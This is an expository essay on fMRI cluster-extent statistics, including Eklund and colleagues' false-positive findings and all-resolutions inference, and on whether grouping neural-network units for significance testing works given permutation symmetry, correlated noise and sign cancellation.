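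Goeman, Górecki and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure in *Cluster extent inference revisited*. The researcher chooses a cut-off for the voxels, such as z = 3.1 (about p = 0.001), and discards every voxel below it. The surviving voxels form contiguous patches, and a patch is significant if it has more than $k$ voxels. To hold the family-wise error rate at 5%, $k$ must satisfy

$$P(\text{largest patch} > k) \le 0.05$$

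when there is no signal anywhere in the brain. The evidence is therefore the size of the patch, but the null hypothesis is the same as Benjamini and Heller's, that none of the voxels in the patch is active.

The smoothness of the noise determines how large $k$ has to be. If the noise were independent from voxel to voxel, the few voxels that passed the cut-off by chance would mostly be isolated, and even a small patch would be surprising. In smooth noise, when one voxel passes by chance, its neighbours tend to pass too, so $k$ has to be larger to prevent noise alone from producing significant patches.

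The traditional way to calculate $k$ is random field theory, which treats the map as a sample from a smooth random surface. It measures smoothness by the width of the bell-shaped blur that would make independent noise equally smooth. The statistician Thomas Nichols explains on the NISOx blog (*Errata for Cluster failure*, 2016) that a box with sides of this width is called a resel, short for resolution element. The number of resels in the brain is

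$$R = \frac{V}{\mathrm{FWHM}_x \times \mathrm{FWHM}_y \times \mathrm{FWHM}_z}$$

where $V$ is the brain's volume and each FWHM ("full width at half maximum") is the width of the blur in one direction. A brain of 328,798 voxels with a blur 8.3 voxels wide contains only about 575 resels.

Woo, Krishnan and Wager (2014), in *Cluster-extent based thresholding in fMRI analyses*, calculated thresholds for a brain of this size and smoothness, which is typical of fMRI studies. To be significant, a patch needs more than 520 voxels with a voxel cut-off of p < 0.001, and more than 1,899 with a cut-off of p < 0.01. The average region in Craddock's 200-region atlas has 735 voxels of the same size, so even the smallest significant patch under the looser cut-off is more than twice as big.

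### False positives in scans without a task

Random field theory relies on assumptions about the shape of the smoothness, and Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) tested them on real scans in *Cluster failure*. They took scans of healthy people lying at rest, invented a task schedule, and analysed the scans as if the people had been performing the task, so any significant result was a false positive. They ran three million group analyses with the three most common software packages and counted how many had at least one significant result, which should be one in 20 at a family-wise error rate of 5%.

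An earlier version of the study, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), drew groups of 20 or 40 from 396 people. With a voxel cut-off of p = 0.01, up to 60% of the analyses produced a false cluster. A cut-off of p = 0.001 worked much better, though Nichols writes on the NISOx blog that the error rate was still almost always above 5%. The error rate for tests of single voxels stayed within 5% and was often well below it.

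The 2015 version also examined a popular rule of thumb, which is to report any patch of at least 10 voxels (80 cubic millimetres) that pass p = 0.001. In most of the software, this produced at least one false cluster in 50% to 90% of analyses. Majer and colleagues used a similar rule in the investment study, but their minimum of 20 voxels was twice the volume, so its error rate was probably lower.

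The main cause was random field theory's assumption that the correlation between two points falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve, which quickly approaches zero. Eklund and colleagues found that distant points were much more correlated than this, so noise formed large patches more often than predicted. This matters most with a loose cut-off, because the patches are then larger and extend further into the distances where the theory underestimates the correlation. The theory also wrongly assumes that smoothness is the same throughout the brain. False clusters were most common in the posterior cingulate, an area near the middle of the brain, and rarest in white matter.

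Researchers disagree about how serious this is for the method. A reply, *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, argues that the test fails only with a loose cut-off, where specialists already knew that the theory's approximations are inaccurate. But in *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols found that in some group analyses all the methods based on such assumptions still had inflated error rates at p = 0.001. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) point out in a commentary that random-field results also depend heavily on the voxel size to which the software resamples the images. The original study used only the default of 2 mm.

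The findings became famous partly because the 2016 paper mistakenly implied that they affected all 40,000 or so published fMRI studies. Neuroskeptic (2016), in *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream*, collected headlines about a software bug that might invalidate 15 years of brain research. The researchers then published a correction. Nichols estimated on the NISOx blog that about 3,500 papers had used the cluster-extent test with a cut-off of p = 0.01 or looser, and that another 13,000 had not corrected for multiple testing. The 2018 paper estimates that the first group makes up at least 10% of 23,000 studies.

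An error rate of 60% means that an analysis has a 60% chance of reporting something when there is nothing to find, not that 60% of published clusters are false. Nichols notes that a study with a very strong effect would probably reach the same conclusion with a correct test, whereas a barely significant cluster might be noise.

### Getting the threshold from the data

A permutation test avoids the assumptions about smoothness. Suppose a study compares two groups of 20 people. If the groups do not differ, their labels are interchangeable. The analyst shuffles the labels, recalculates the whole map, records the size of the largest patch and repeats this thousands of times. The threshold $k$ is the size that the largest patch exceeds in only 5% of the shuffled maps. Each shuffled map comes from the same scans, so it has the same long-range correlations and uneven smoothness as the original.

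In the tests on resting scans, shuffling the group labels worked for every comparison of two groups. Permutation was less reliable for the more common design, in which one group performs a task and the analyst tests whether the average response differs from zero. This design has no labels to shuffle, so the software reverses the sign of randomly chosen people's maps, which is valid only if the noise is symmetric around zero. Heartbeat, breathing and other artefacts can make the noise asymmetric by affecting many people in the same way. In their 2018 paper, Eklund and colleagues reduced the error rate to 5% in all three datasets by removing the artefacts and testing for increases and decreases together. One dataset needed cleaning software trained on its own scans.

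### The larger the cluster, the less precise the finding

Even a test with a perfect error rate only shows that a cluster contains signal somewhere. Woo and colleagues illustrate this with a study in which 33 people received painful heat. With a voxel cut-off of p < 0.01, the map showed activity in many areas linked to pain, including the insula, the thalamus and the cingulate cortex. But this activity formed only two clusters, one of which covered more than 11 anatomical regions. The test supported the claim that at least one voxel in that cluster responded to pain, but not that the insula did.

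A significant cluster shows only that at least one of its voxels is active. This is a weaker statement about a cluster of 8,000 voxels than about one of 100, even though the larger cluster looks like a major finding. This is called the spatial specificity paradox.

Woo and colleagues tested how much of a typical cluster is real by adding artificial signals to scans of 23 people, in 29 regions that together made up about 2% of the brain. With a cut-off of p < 0.01, between 44% and 71% of the voxels in the significant clusters had no added signal, and the share was highest when the signal was strong. Stricter cut-offs reduced this share, but never to an acceptable level.

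Researchers often just use their software's default cut-off. Woo and colleagues surveyed 814 fMRI papers from 2010 and 2011, of which 607 used the cluster-extent test. Among users of a package whose default was p < 0.01, 65% used 0.01, compared with 7% among users of a package whose default was p < 0.001. They recommend a cut-off no looser than 0.001, and advise testing single voxels instead when a study has enough data.

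An ordinary test of the parts of a significant cluster has the same bias as uncorrected trimming if it uses the data used to find the cluster, because the analyst chose the cluster for its high values.

### Bounding the share of active voxels

All-resolutions inference, which Rosenblatt, Finos and colleagues (2018) introduced in *All-Resolutions Inference for brain imaging*, avoids this problem. It gives a lower limit on the proportion of a cluster's voxels that are active, instead of testing whether the cluster contains any signal. If the limit is high, the cluster's size is no longer a problem. If it is low, the researcher can test smaller parts of the cluster, down to single voxels, without collecting new data.

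The method tests the hypothesis of no signal for groups of voxels and uses the results to work out how many voxels could be inactive. The test for each group is the Simes test. It sorts the group's $m$ p-values and rejects the hypothesis if, for at least one rank $i$,

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i\alpha}{m}$$

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses the same limits, but here passing one of them lets us conclude only that the group contains some signal.

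If four voxels have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.6, and $\alpha$ is 0.05, the test rejects the hypothesis for all four together because 0.004 is below 0.05/4. It also rejects the hypothesis for every group of three, but not for the pair with p-values of 0.03 and 0.6, because 0.03 is above 0.05/2 and 0.6 is above 0.05. At most two voxels can therefore be inactive, so at least two of the four, or 50%, are active.

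A whole brain has far too many groups to test one by one, but mathematical shortcuts give the same answer. A group counts as rejected only if the test rejects it and every larger group that contains it. This requirement makes the limits valid for all possible clusters at once. The test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the set of all truly inactive voxels. If it doesn't reject that set, no part of the set counts as rejected either, and every limit in the brain is correct. The researcher can therefore choose clusters after seeing the results, as *Selective inference for fMRI cluster-wise analysis, issues, and recommendations* (2023) also explains.

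However, the limits can be very cautious, because the Simes test makes inefficient use of strongly correlated data such as brain scans. *Permutation-based true discovery proportions for functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging cluster analysis* (2020) addresses this weakness with a version based on permutations.

Goeman and colleagues keep the same logic but replace the Simes test with the cluster-extent test. Every cluster that is significant in the ordinary way then gets a limit above zero, and the overall error rate stays at 5%. They applied this to scans of 80 people doing a memory task, comparing a harder version with an easier one. The voxel cut-off was z = 3.1, and permutations gave a threshold of 72 voxels. Six clusters passed:

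| Cluster | Voxels | Active share, at least |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8,870 | 37% |
| B | 8,526 | 40% |
| C | 7,956 | 33% |
| D | 6,652 | 37% |
| E | 350 | 19% |
| F | 100 | 10% |

Under the ordinary interpretation, cluster F is the most precise finding because it narrows the signal down to 100 voxels. Judged by the lower limits on active voxels, the four large clusters are the main results, with at least 2,400 in each. Cluster C overlaps heavily with the cerebellum but extends beyond it, so the ordinary test on C cannot establish that the cerebellum is active. Testing the cerebellum directly with the new method shows that at least 5.8% of it is active.

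Researchers can also choose a minimum share of active voxels first, such as 70%, and then look for clusters that meet it. The method in *Adaptive Cluster Thresholding with Spatial Activation Guarantees Using All-resolutions Inference* (Chen, Goeman and colleagues, 2022) finds the largest clusters guaranteed to reach that minimum, and researchers can try as many values as they like.

The Simes version needs only a list of p-values, not the voxels' locations, so a researcher could also apply it to the units of a neural network. For the group of 300 Llama units that respond more to sentences than to non-words, it might show that at least 200 do so individually. That would be much more informative than a significant average. It would still not show that the group is a distinct part of the network, because the method gives only lower limits on the number of units that respond. Even if the limit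 for the units outside the group were zero, many of them might respond just as strongly without the test detecting it.

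## When testing groups detects more than testing units

Averaging a group cancels some of its noise, but it also dilutes the signal if only some of the members respond. Whether the group is easier to detect than its members depends on how many of them respond and how much noise they share.

### The gain from averaging

Take a group of $c$ members, a share $h$ of which respond to the task. Suppose each responding member has an expected Z-score of $\mu$ and the rest have 0. The average of the $c$ scores then has an expected value of $h\mu$. If the noise is independent from member to member, the average has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{c}$, so the group's expected Z-score is

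$$Z_{group} = \frac{h\mu}{1/\sqrt{c}} = h\sqrt{c}\;\mu$$

The group's score is therefore $h\sqrt{c}$ times that of one responding member. Averaging helps if $h\sqrt{c} > 1$, meaning that more than $\sqrt{c}$ members respond.

The average cluster in the investment study by Majer and colleagues had 207 voxels. Averaging such a cluster gives about the same expected Z-score as testing one responding voxel when about $\sqrt{207} \approx 14.4$ voxels respond, or 7% of the cluster. Suppose instead that all 207 voxels respond, each with an expected Z-score of only 1. With a Bonferroni correction for 200,000 voxels, the chance of detecting even one of them is below 1%. The cluster's expected Z-score is 14.4, far above the corrected threshold of 3.9 for 1,000 clusters.

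The rule compares the group with a single responding member chosen in advance, so it omits two effects. Clusters face a lower threshold because there are fewer of them, which reduces the break-even share from 7% to about 5.4%. But a voxel-by-voxel analysis can detect any of the responding voxels. If 14 of the 207 voxels respond, each with an expected score of 4, the cluster has about a 50% chance of passing its threshold. Each responding voxel has a 15% chance of passing the stricter voxel threshold, but the chance that at least one of the 14 passes is about 90%. Near the break-even point, testing single voxels is therefore more likely to detect a response, and it also shows where the response is.

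The same square root appears in statistical theory. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) studies how best to tell whether any of $p$ possible effects in a regression is real. A pooled test, the analysis of variance, is close to optimal if around $\sqrt{p}$ or more of the effects are real. Testing each effect separately is optimal if about $p^{1/4}$ or fewer are real. For 10,000 possible effects, these limits are roughly 100 and 10, but the numbers are only a guide because the theory describes very large problems.

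Between the two limits, neither approach is optimal, and both can fail completely. Arias-Castro and colleagues recommend a third method, higher criticism, which counts small p-values and compares the count with what chance would produce. Among 207 members without signal, about two should have a p-value below 0.01. Ten would be 5.5 standard deviations above the expected count if the members were independent, but the method would not identify which of the ten are real. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* shows that the method works without advance knowledge of how many effects are real or how strong they are.

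### When members share noise

Averaging cannot cancel noise that all the members have in common. If the noise of two members has an average correlation of $r$, the variance of the group's average is $(1+(c-1)r)/c$ instead of $1/c$, and the gain becomes

$$\frac{Z_{group}}{\mu} = h\sqrt{\frac{c}{1+(c-1)r}}$$

The fraction under the square root is the group's effective number of independent members. At $r$ = 0.1, a cluster of 207 voxels is equivalent to only 9.6 independent ones. The break-even share rises from 7% to 32%, so 67 voxels have to respond instead of 15.

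| Members in the group | Break-even share, independent noise | $r$ = 0.01 | $r$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20% | 22% | 37% |
| 100 | 10% | 14% | 33% |
| 207 | 7% | 12% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 10.5% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 32% |

Adding members soon stops helping, because a group is equivalent to at most about $1/r$ independent members. As the group grows, the gain approaches $h/\sqrt{r}$. If $r$ is greater than $h^2$, the gain stays below 1 however large the group is.

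Geneticists make the same correction when they test sets of genes. The CAMERA test, which *A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods* describes, inflates the variance by $1+(m-1)\bar\rho$ for a set of $m$ genes with average correlation $\bar\rho$. *Reduced Detection of Human Orphan Gene Transcripts in Disease Tissue* applied it to sets of RNA transcripts, the copies that cells make of their genes. One set had 1,538 transcripts with an average correlation of 0.185, and was worth 5.4 independent transcripts. Another had only 611, but their average correlation was 0.020, so it was worth 45.7. (The first correlation comes from limited data and may be too high.)

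Noise in fMRI is often far more correlated than this. In the CEAD simulation with smoothed noise, the cluster mean scored only 4% higher than the average voxel, even though every voxel carried the response. An analyst who knew which members of a cluster respond could subtract the others as a noise reference, but would already have localised the response.

### Groups drawn at random

Suppose 1% of Llama's 131,072 units track some behaviour, and a researcher who doesn't know how they are arranged groups the units at random. Every group then has an $h$ of about 1%, whatever its size. Testing a group of $c$ units detects more than testing single units when $0.01\sqrt{c}$ exceeds 1, which takes more than 10,000 units.

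That leaves about 13 groups in the whole network. Each would contain 100 of the units that track the behaviour, give or take 10, so the groups would be almost interchangeable. If one passed the test, most of the others probably would too, and the researcher would learn almost nothing about where those units are. Fewer tests allow a lower threshold, and accounting for this reduces the break-even size to about 3,700 members, or 35 groups, which is hardly better. These estimates also assume that the noise is independent between units. With an $h$ of 1%, random grouping is useless at any size if the average noise correlation is above 0.0001.

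Smaller random groups would make the signal hard to detect. A group of 100 would contain one tracking unit on average, and if that unit had an expected Z-score of 10, the group's expected score would be 1.

This problem does not arise in the brain because responding voxels lie close together. If 1% of voxels respond, they may include almost every voxel in a few clusters and none in the rest. Grouping is useful in a network only if it concentrates the responding units in the same way. A group of 100 needs at least ten responding units, which is ten times the network's average. Grouping units by co-activation might achieve this, but units that are active together probably also share noise. If it raised $h$ to 30% in groups of 100, the gain would be 3 with independent noise, 2.1 with a noise correlation of 0.01, and only 0.9 with a noise correlation of 0.1.

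### Members that respond in opposite directions

These calculations assume that all the responding members respond in the same direction. If a share $h_+$ of the members rise and a share $h_-$ fall by the same amount, the gain with independent noise is

$$|h_+ - h_-|\sqrt{c}$$

Suppose 100 units all respond, each with an expected Z-score of either 3 or −3. The group's expected score is 30 if they all rise, 6 if 60 rise and 40 fall, and 0 if 50 rise and 50 fall.

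Such splits are likely in a network. In Llama, a unit's sign can be reversed, along with the weights into and out of it, without changing the model's output. Whether a unit rises or falls when the model refuses a request therefore depends largely on chance during training. If the signs are random, most of the responses cancel, and the group typically scores about $\sqrt{h}$ times as high as one responding member. Since $h$ cannot exceed 1, plain averaging then gains nothing, however large the group.

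AlKhamissi and colleagues avoid cancellation by testing each unit separately. But they keep only units with positive t-values, so their language network leaves out units that are less active for sentences than for non-words.

Squaring the scores before adding them up is another way to avoid cancellation. Geneticists have compared tests with and without this step on rare gene variants, some of which raise the risk of a disease while others protect against it. *Beyond Rare-Variant Association Testing* describes the burden test, which adds up the variants' scores and squares the total, and SKAT, which squares each score first. The burden test found the fewest true variants when about half of them were protective. In the simulations in *RAREsim2*, SKAT was much more powerful when effects went in both directions. The burden test was more powerful when all the effects went in the same direction,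 but only if a large enough share of the variants had an effect.

Squaring works worst for weak, widespread effects, which are the ones that most need pooling. If 100 units each have an expected Z-score of 0.5 in the same direction, a test of their average has an expected Z-score of 5, but the sum of their squares is only about 1.8 standard deviations above what noise alone would produce. If half the effects were negative, the expected score for the average would fall to 0. The sum of squares would still be about 1.8 standard deviations above noise, but that is probably not enough to pass a corrected threshold.

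A leading factor can do better because it gives each member its own weight, which may be negative. If half the units rise when the other half fall, the first principal component gives the two halves opposite signs, and their responses add up. But this works only if the behaviour is the main thing that the units have in common. Suppose every pair of units has a noise correlation of $r$, equal numbers rise and fall, and the behaviour adds variance to each responding unit equal to a fraction $v$ of its noise variance. The leading factor follows the behaviour only if

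$$hv > r$$

Suppose 30% of the units respond, the model refuses half the prompts, and a responding unit's average differs by one standard deviation between refused and answered prompts. Then $v$ is 0.25 and $hv$ is 0.075. The factor tracks refusal if the noise correlation is 0.05, but at 0.1 it tracks the shared noise and misses refusal altogether. If only 1% of the prompts are refusals, $v$ falls to about 0.01 and $hv$ to 0.003, so the factor will almost certainly follow something else. An analyst should therefore compute the factor on prompts that include plenty of refusals.

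A few units can also dominate the factor because their values are large. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) notes that language models tend to have a few very large activations. Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation before computing the factor reduces this problem.

Researchers could instead use labelled prompts to find which units' activations fall, reverse the signs of those units, and take a plain average. They would then have to test that average on new prompts, because reversing signs can produce a high score from noise alone. If they reversed every negative Z-score among 100 pure-noise units, the group would score about 8 on the original prompts.

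### Where the variation in a network comes from

Recordings of a network's activations have almost no measurement noise, unlike brain scans. Khatri ran the same prompts through three models in batches of different sizes. Batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. In 32-bit arithmetic, at least 99.9% of the prompt activation vectors of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, were bit-for-bit identical across batch sizes. In bfloat16, a less precise format that many models use, changing the batch size altered the two models' activations by about 1%, in no consistent direction.

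Rounding has a larger effect once the model starts generating text. In bfloat16, runs with different batch sizes had produced different tokens by the 20th token in 25% of cases, after which the model was processing different text. Khatri trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, and found that changes in batch size or number format altered only 0.076% of their classifications on prompts, but 12.9% when the generated tokens had diverged. Researchers can therefore get more repeatable activations by measuring them on fixed text.

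A network produces nearly the same activations each time it reads the same text, so nearly all the variation comes from the choice of prompts. Two refused prompts produce different activations because they differ in topic, length and wording. These differences are noise to a researcher studying refusal, but the network does respond to them, and many units may respond to the same ones. If the refused prompts happen to be longer than the accepted ones, the results for every unit that tracks length will be biased, and pooling the units will not remove that bias.

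Using more prompts reduces this variation for every unit at once. If a unit's average differs by $d$ standard deviations between two sets of $n$ independent prompts, its expected Z-score is

$$Z = d\sqrt{n/2}$$

The score grows with the square root of the number of prompts, so a grouping with a gain of 3 raises it as much as using nine times as many prompts would. The extra prompts, however, don't blur the units together. AlKhamissi and colleagues would need 2,160 sentences and as many non-word strings instead of 240 of each, which is easy with a language model. A typical fMRI session for the same contrast uses 96, and running nine sessions per person would be expensive.

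The prompts also have to be varied. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, looked for circuits, the sets of connections that a network relies on for a task. One task was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, in sentences built from several templates. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Testing more sentences from one group would give a steadier estimate of that group's circuit but reveal nothing about the other's.

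The formula for correlated units also applies to prompts. If a unit's activations for prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, 5,000 prompts from five templates give about as much information as 50 independent prompts. Adding another 5,000 from the same templates barely increases that number, while adding 5,000 from five new templates doubles it.

Testing a component's effect directly does not remove the problem. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated exactly how much individual components affected a model's output on single inputs, and found that the effect varied greatly from one input to the next. Since the calculation was exact, the variation reflects real differences in how the model handles each input. A component's measured effect therefore depends partly on the prompts chosen.

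### Enough data makes nearly everything significant

With enough prompts, researchers can make almost any real difference significant, however small. Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues (2012) saw this happen in the brain when they averaged a very large number of scans of people doing a simple visual task that also required attention. According to the abstract on the *BOLD Connectivity Dynamics* page of the US National Institute of Mental Health, signals in more than 95% of the brain followed the timing of the task. They concluded that ordinary fMRI maps show only a few active patches because the data are noisy and the models of the response are too strict, not because only a few areas take part.

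A later study, *Whole-brain, gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes with simple tasks* (2023), found significant changes in nearly every region, including white matter and areas with no expected role in the task. The two grey and two white matter regions it examined in detail showed no such changes at rest, so the method alone does not seem to produce them. Some of the weaker changes may reflect breathing or alertness that follows the rhythm of the task. The strongest responses were still in the expected places, such as the visual cortex for visual tasks, so the size of the response distinguished these areas from the rest of the brain even though significance no longer did.

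A network would reach this point much sooner. With 100,000 refused and 100,000 answered prompts, a unit with a $d$ of 0.03 has an expected Z-score of 6.7, enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for all 131,072 units. Yet its activation on a single prompt gives almost no information about whether the network refused it. If its activations are normally distributed, a random refused prompt produces a higher activation than a random answered one 50.8% of the time, compared with 76% for a unit with a $d$ of 1.

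For the same reason, a small number of significant units is not good evidence that a function is localised. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) used several contrasts to look for units involved in social reasoning in language models. With one combined contrast, often less than 1% of a model's units were significant. That percentage depends on the number of test items as well as the model, and more items would probably raise it. The study also selected units on 90% of the items and tested them on the remaining 10%, repeating this ten times. This is a good way to check whether the selected units respond reliably, but does not show that the other units don't respond.

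When data are plentiful, comparing effect sizes such as $d$ makes more sense, because they do not grow with the number of prompts. AlKhamissi and colleagues' ranking already does this in effect. They used equal numbers of sentences and non-word strings, so each unit's t-value is its $d$ multiplied by the same constant, and the top 1% by t-value is also the top 1% by effect size. More sentences would make the ranking more accurate without changing what it measures. Researchers who also want a test can set a minimum effect in advance, such as $d = 0.5$, and test whether each unit's effect exceeds it.

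Effect sizes for whole groups need more care, because averaging reduces the variation between prompts and so inflates $d$. If 10,000 units each have a $d$ of 0.03 in the same direction and independent noise, their average has a $d$ of 3. The average separates the two conditions almost perfectly, although each unit does little better than chance. Reporting the distribution of effect sizes within the group would be more informative.

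### Where pooling could still help

Pooling is most useful when examples of the behaviour are rare. Suppose researchers have 20 conversations in which a model deceived a user, and as many ordinary conversations as they like. With $n_1$ examples of the behaviour and $n_2$ without it, a unit's expected score is

$$Z = \frac{d}{\sqrt{1/n_1 + 1/n_2}}$$

Adding more ordinary conversations cannot raise a unit's expected score above $d\sqrt{20}$, or about $4.5d$. A unit therefore needs a $d$ of about 1.1 for its expected score to reach the Bonferroni threshold for 131,072 units.

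Suppose the researchers have groups of 100 units, and in one group 30 units respond in the same direction. If the noise correlation is 0.01, a $d$ of about 0.42 in each of the 30 units is enough for the group to reach the group threshold. If the correlation is 0.1, the required $d$ rises to about 0.97, and most of the advantage over testing single units is gone. The researchers don't need examples of deception to build the groups, so they could use ordinary conversations for that and save all 20 deception examples for the test.

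Labels can also be scarce because people have to write or judge the examples. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units involved in understanding other minds using ten stories about people with false beliefs and ten about outdated photographs or maps. That is enough to find the corresponding network in a human brain, but the results in language models were inconsistent. With ten stories per condition, a unit's expected Z-score is only about $2.2d$, so many units could have entered the top 1% by chance. Some models may also have no such network. Pooling might help distinguish these explanations, but writing another hundred stories would be simpler and would still allow each unit to be tested separately.

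The gain is largest when an effect is weak and spread over many units. With the 20 deceptive conversations, a unit with a $d$ of 0.2 has an expected Z-score of 0.9, which is too small to detect. A thousand such units, all responding in the same direction with a noise correlation of 0.01, have a combined Z-score of about 8.5. Pooling would reveal a difference that testing single units would miss, but an effect spread that evenly may not have a more precise location.

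## Whether network units have neighbours and fixed axes

The main objection to cluster-level testing of networks is that their units have no neighbours. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Testing groups is better than testing single units only if the groups concentrate the units that respond.
2. In a brain scan, position supplies such groups, because neighbouring tissue tends to respond alike.
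3. The only position a network unit has is its number in the layer.
4. That number is arbitrary, so two units with adjacent numbers are no more alike than any other two.

If all four premises are true, groups of adjacent units are random and useless for localisation. The premises about statistics and the brain are well supported, and it is a mathematical fact that the numbering of units is arbitrary in most layers. The weakest premise is that units have no other position, because some parts of a network have an order that affects what the network computes. The argument also does not rule out grouping units by similarity instead of position.

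### Reordering three hidden units

A simple network with one hidden layer computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x + b_j)$$

where $w_j$ holds the incoming weights of hidden unit $j$, $b_j$ is a constant, $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function and $a_j$ is the unit's outgoing weight. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) uses this sum to show that the order of the units is arbitrary, since a sum is the same in any order.

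Take three hidden units, the input $x = (2, 1)$, constants of zero, and the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

| Unit | Incoming weights | Activation | Outgoing weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The output is 4 − 1 + 3 = 6. If we swap units 2 and 3 along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the output is 4 + 3 − 1 = 6, and the two networks also agree on every other input. The original units 1 and 2 are no longer adjacent. If the outgoing weights had stayed in place, the output would have been 4 − 3 + 1 = 2, so a unit's connections affect the output but its number doesn't.

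This property is called permutation symmetry. Three units can be ordered in six ways. A hidden layer in Llama has 14,336 neurons, and the number of ways to order them has more than 53,000 digits.

Ordinary training draws every unit's starting weights from the same random distribution and updates every unit by the same rule, so all orders of the finished units are equally likely and their numbering is uninformative. Permutation symmetry alone does not prove this, because a different training process could tend to put similar units side by side even if the network would work equally well in any other order.

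The numbering also differs from one trained network to the next. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) gradually changed the weights of one independently trained model into those of another along a straight line. If the units aren't matched first, the models in between tend to perform badly, and for transformers, reordering the neurons often wasn't enough to fix this. When Theus and colleagues also matched the models' other parts, using some of the freedoms described below, they found paths between GPT-2 models, and between image transformers, on which performance dropped little or not at all. So two networks can be much more alike than their numbering suggests, but a researcher can't use a unit's number in one network to work out where to look in another, as they can with a coordinate in the brain.

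### A shuffling test

If someone shuffled the voxels of a brain scan, so that each kept its time series but moved to a random place, every voxel's t-value and the list of significant voxels would stay the same. But the parcellation would be lost, because touching voxels would now come from unrelated parts of the brain. Each of the 1,000 clusters in a study like the one by Majer and colleagues would be a random sample of the whole brain.

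Shuffling a network's hidden units along with their weights does no comparable damage, because groups of adjacent units were already random before the shuffle.

The same idea gives a practical test for any proposed layout of units. Let $E$ be the set of pairs that the layout treats as neighbours, and calculate their average correlation:

$$A = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(j,k)\in E} \left|\mathrm{corr}(a_j, a_k)\right|$$

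where $a_j$ is now the activation of unit $j$ over a set of inputs. (The absolute value is there because the sign of a unit is often arbitrary.) Then assign the units to random places in the layout, recalculate $A$, and repeat this a few thousand times. If the real value is no higher than most of the shuffled ones, the layout gives no evidence about which units behave alike. The numbering of an ordinary hidden layer should fail this test.

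Passing it would not prove that the layout has functional borders. Random patches of cortex would pass easily.

### The axes a network does have

| Axis | Can the order change freely? | What a cluster would locate |
|---|---|---|
| Position in a feature map | No | A region of the image |
| Token position | No | A stretch of the text |
| Depth | No | A run of consecutive blocks |
| Head or expert | Yes, but membership is fixed | One component of the network |
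| Number within a layer | Yes | Nothing |

Convolutional networks are the most like a brain scan because the positions within each feature map have a natural order, although the maps themselves don't. Zhou, Finn and Harrison (2024), in *Universal Neural Functionals*, note that rearranging the spatial positions in a filter changes what the network does, whereas rearranging hidden neurons doesn't. Neighbouring positions in a map apply the same filter to overlapping parts of the image, so their activations tend to be similar. The normalised cut, Ward's algorithm and the cluster-extent test can all be applied directly to these positions.

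Every position in a feature map detects the same feature, so a cluster of positions locates something in the picture, not in the network. If a researcher contrasts photographs with and without dogs, and the dogs are usually in the middle, the significant cluster will be in the middle of the map. If the dogs were elsewhere in the photographs, the cluster would be elsewhere too. To find out which maps respond to dogs, the researcher has to compare the maps, which have no order.

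Token position has the same limitation. Tokens have a meaningful order, so a researcher could look for a run of neighbouring tokens where refused and answered prompts differ. This would show when the difference appears as the model processes the prompt, but not which units are responsible for it. The prompts also have to be aligned. If the seventh token is a verb in one prompt and part of a name in another, averaging over prompts at position seven mixes different things, as averaging misaligned brains does. Prompts built from a single template avoid this problem, but the result may apply only to that template.

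Depth is closer to a location inside the network. Each transformer block adds its update to the list it receives, so the outputs of neighbouring blocks are usually similar. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) moved the outputs of neurons to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers, which suggests that the same direction can be compared at different depths.

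Cluster methods work along this axis, but it is short. Llama's 32 blocks allow only 528 runs of consecutive blocks. A cluster's length can also mislead. If block 10 adds a signal and nothing later removes it, the signal appears in all 23 outputs from block 10 to block 32, although only one block produced it. In that case, the start of the run is more informative than its length.

### Heads, experts and branches

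A transformer's architecture already defines some groups. The attention part of each block has several heads, each of which moves information between tokens. Llama has 32 heads in each of its 32 blocks, or 1,024 in total, which is close to the number of clusters in the investment study. The heads in a block have no meaningful order, but cluster-level testing doesn't need one as long as we know which numbers belong to which head.

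The numbers within a head are a different matter. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, explain that the values a head passes on can be mixed together by any invertible matrix, as long as the next weight matrix undoes the mixing. The mean of a head's numbers is therefore a poor summary, since an equivalent network could have a completely different mean. Hotelling's $T^2$, a version of the t-test for several variables at once, avoids this. With $n$ sentences and $n$ non-word strings, it is

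$$T^2 = \frac{n}{2}\,(\bar a_S - \bar a_N)^\top C^{-1} (\bar a_S - \bar a_N)$$

where $\bar a_S$ and $\bar a_N$ are the head's average outputs in the two conditions and $C$ is their pooled covariance matrix. Mixing the numbers changes the averages and the covariance in ways that cancel, so $T^2$ stays the same. It needs more prompts than the head has numbers. Llama's heads each have 128, so the 480 strings used by AlKhamissi and colleagues would be enough.

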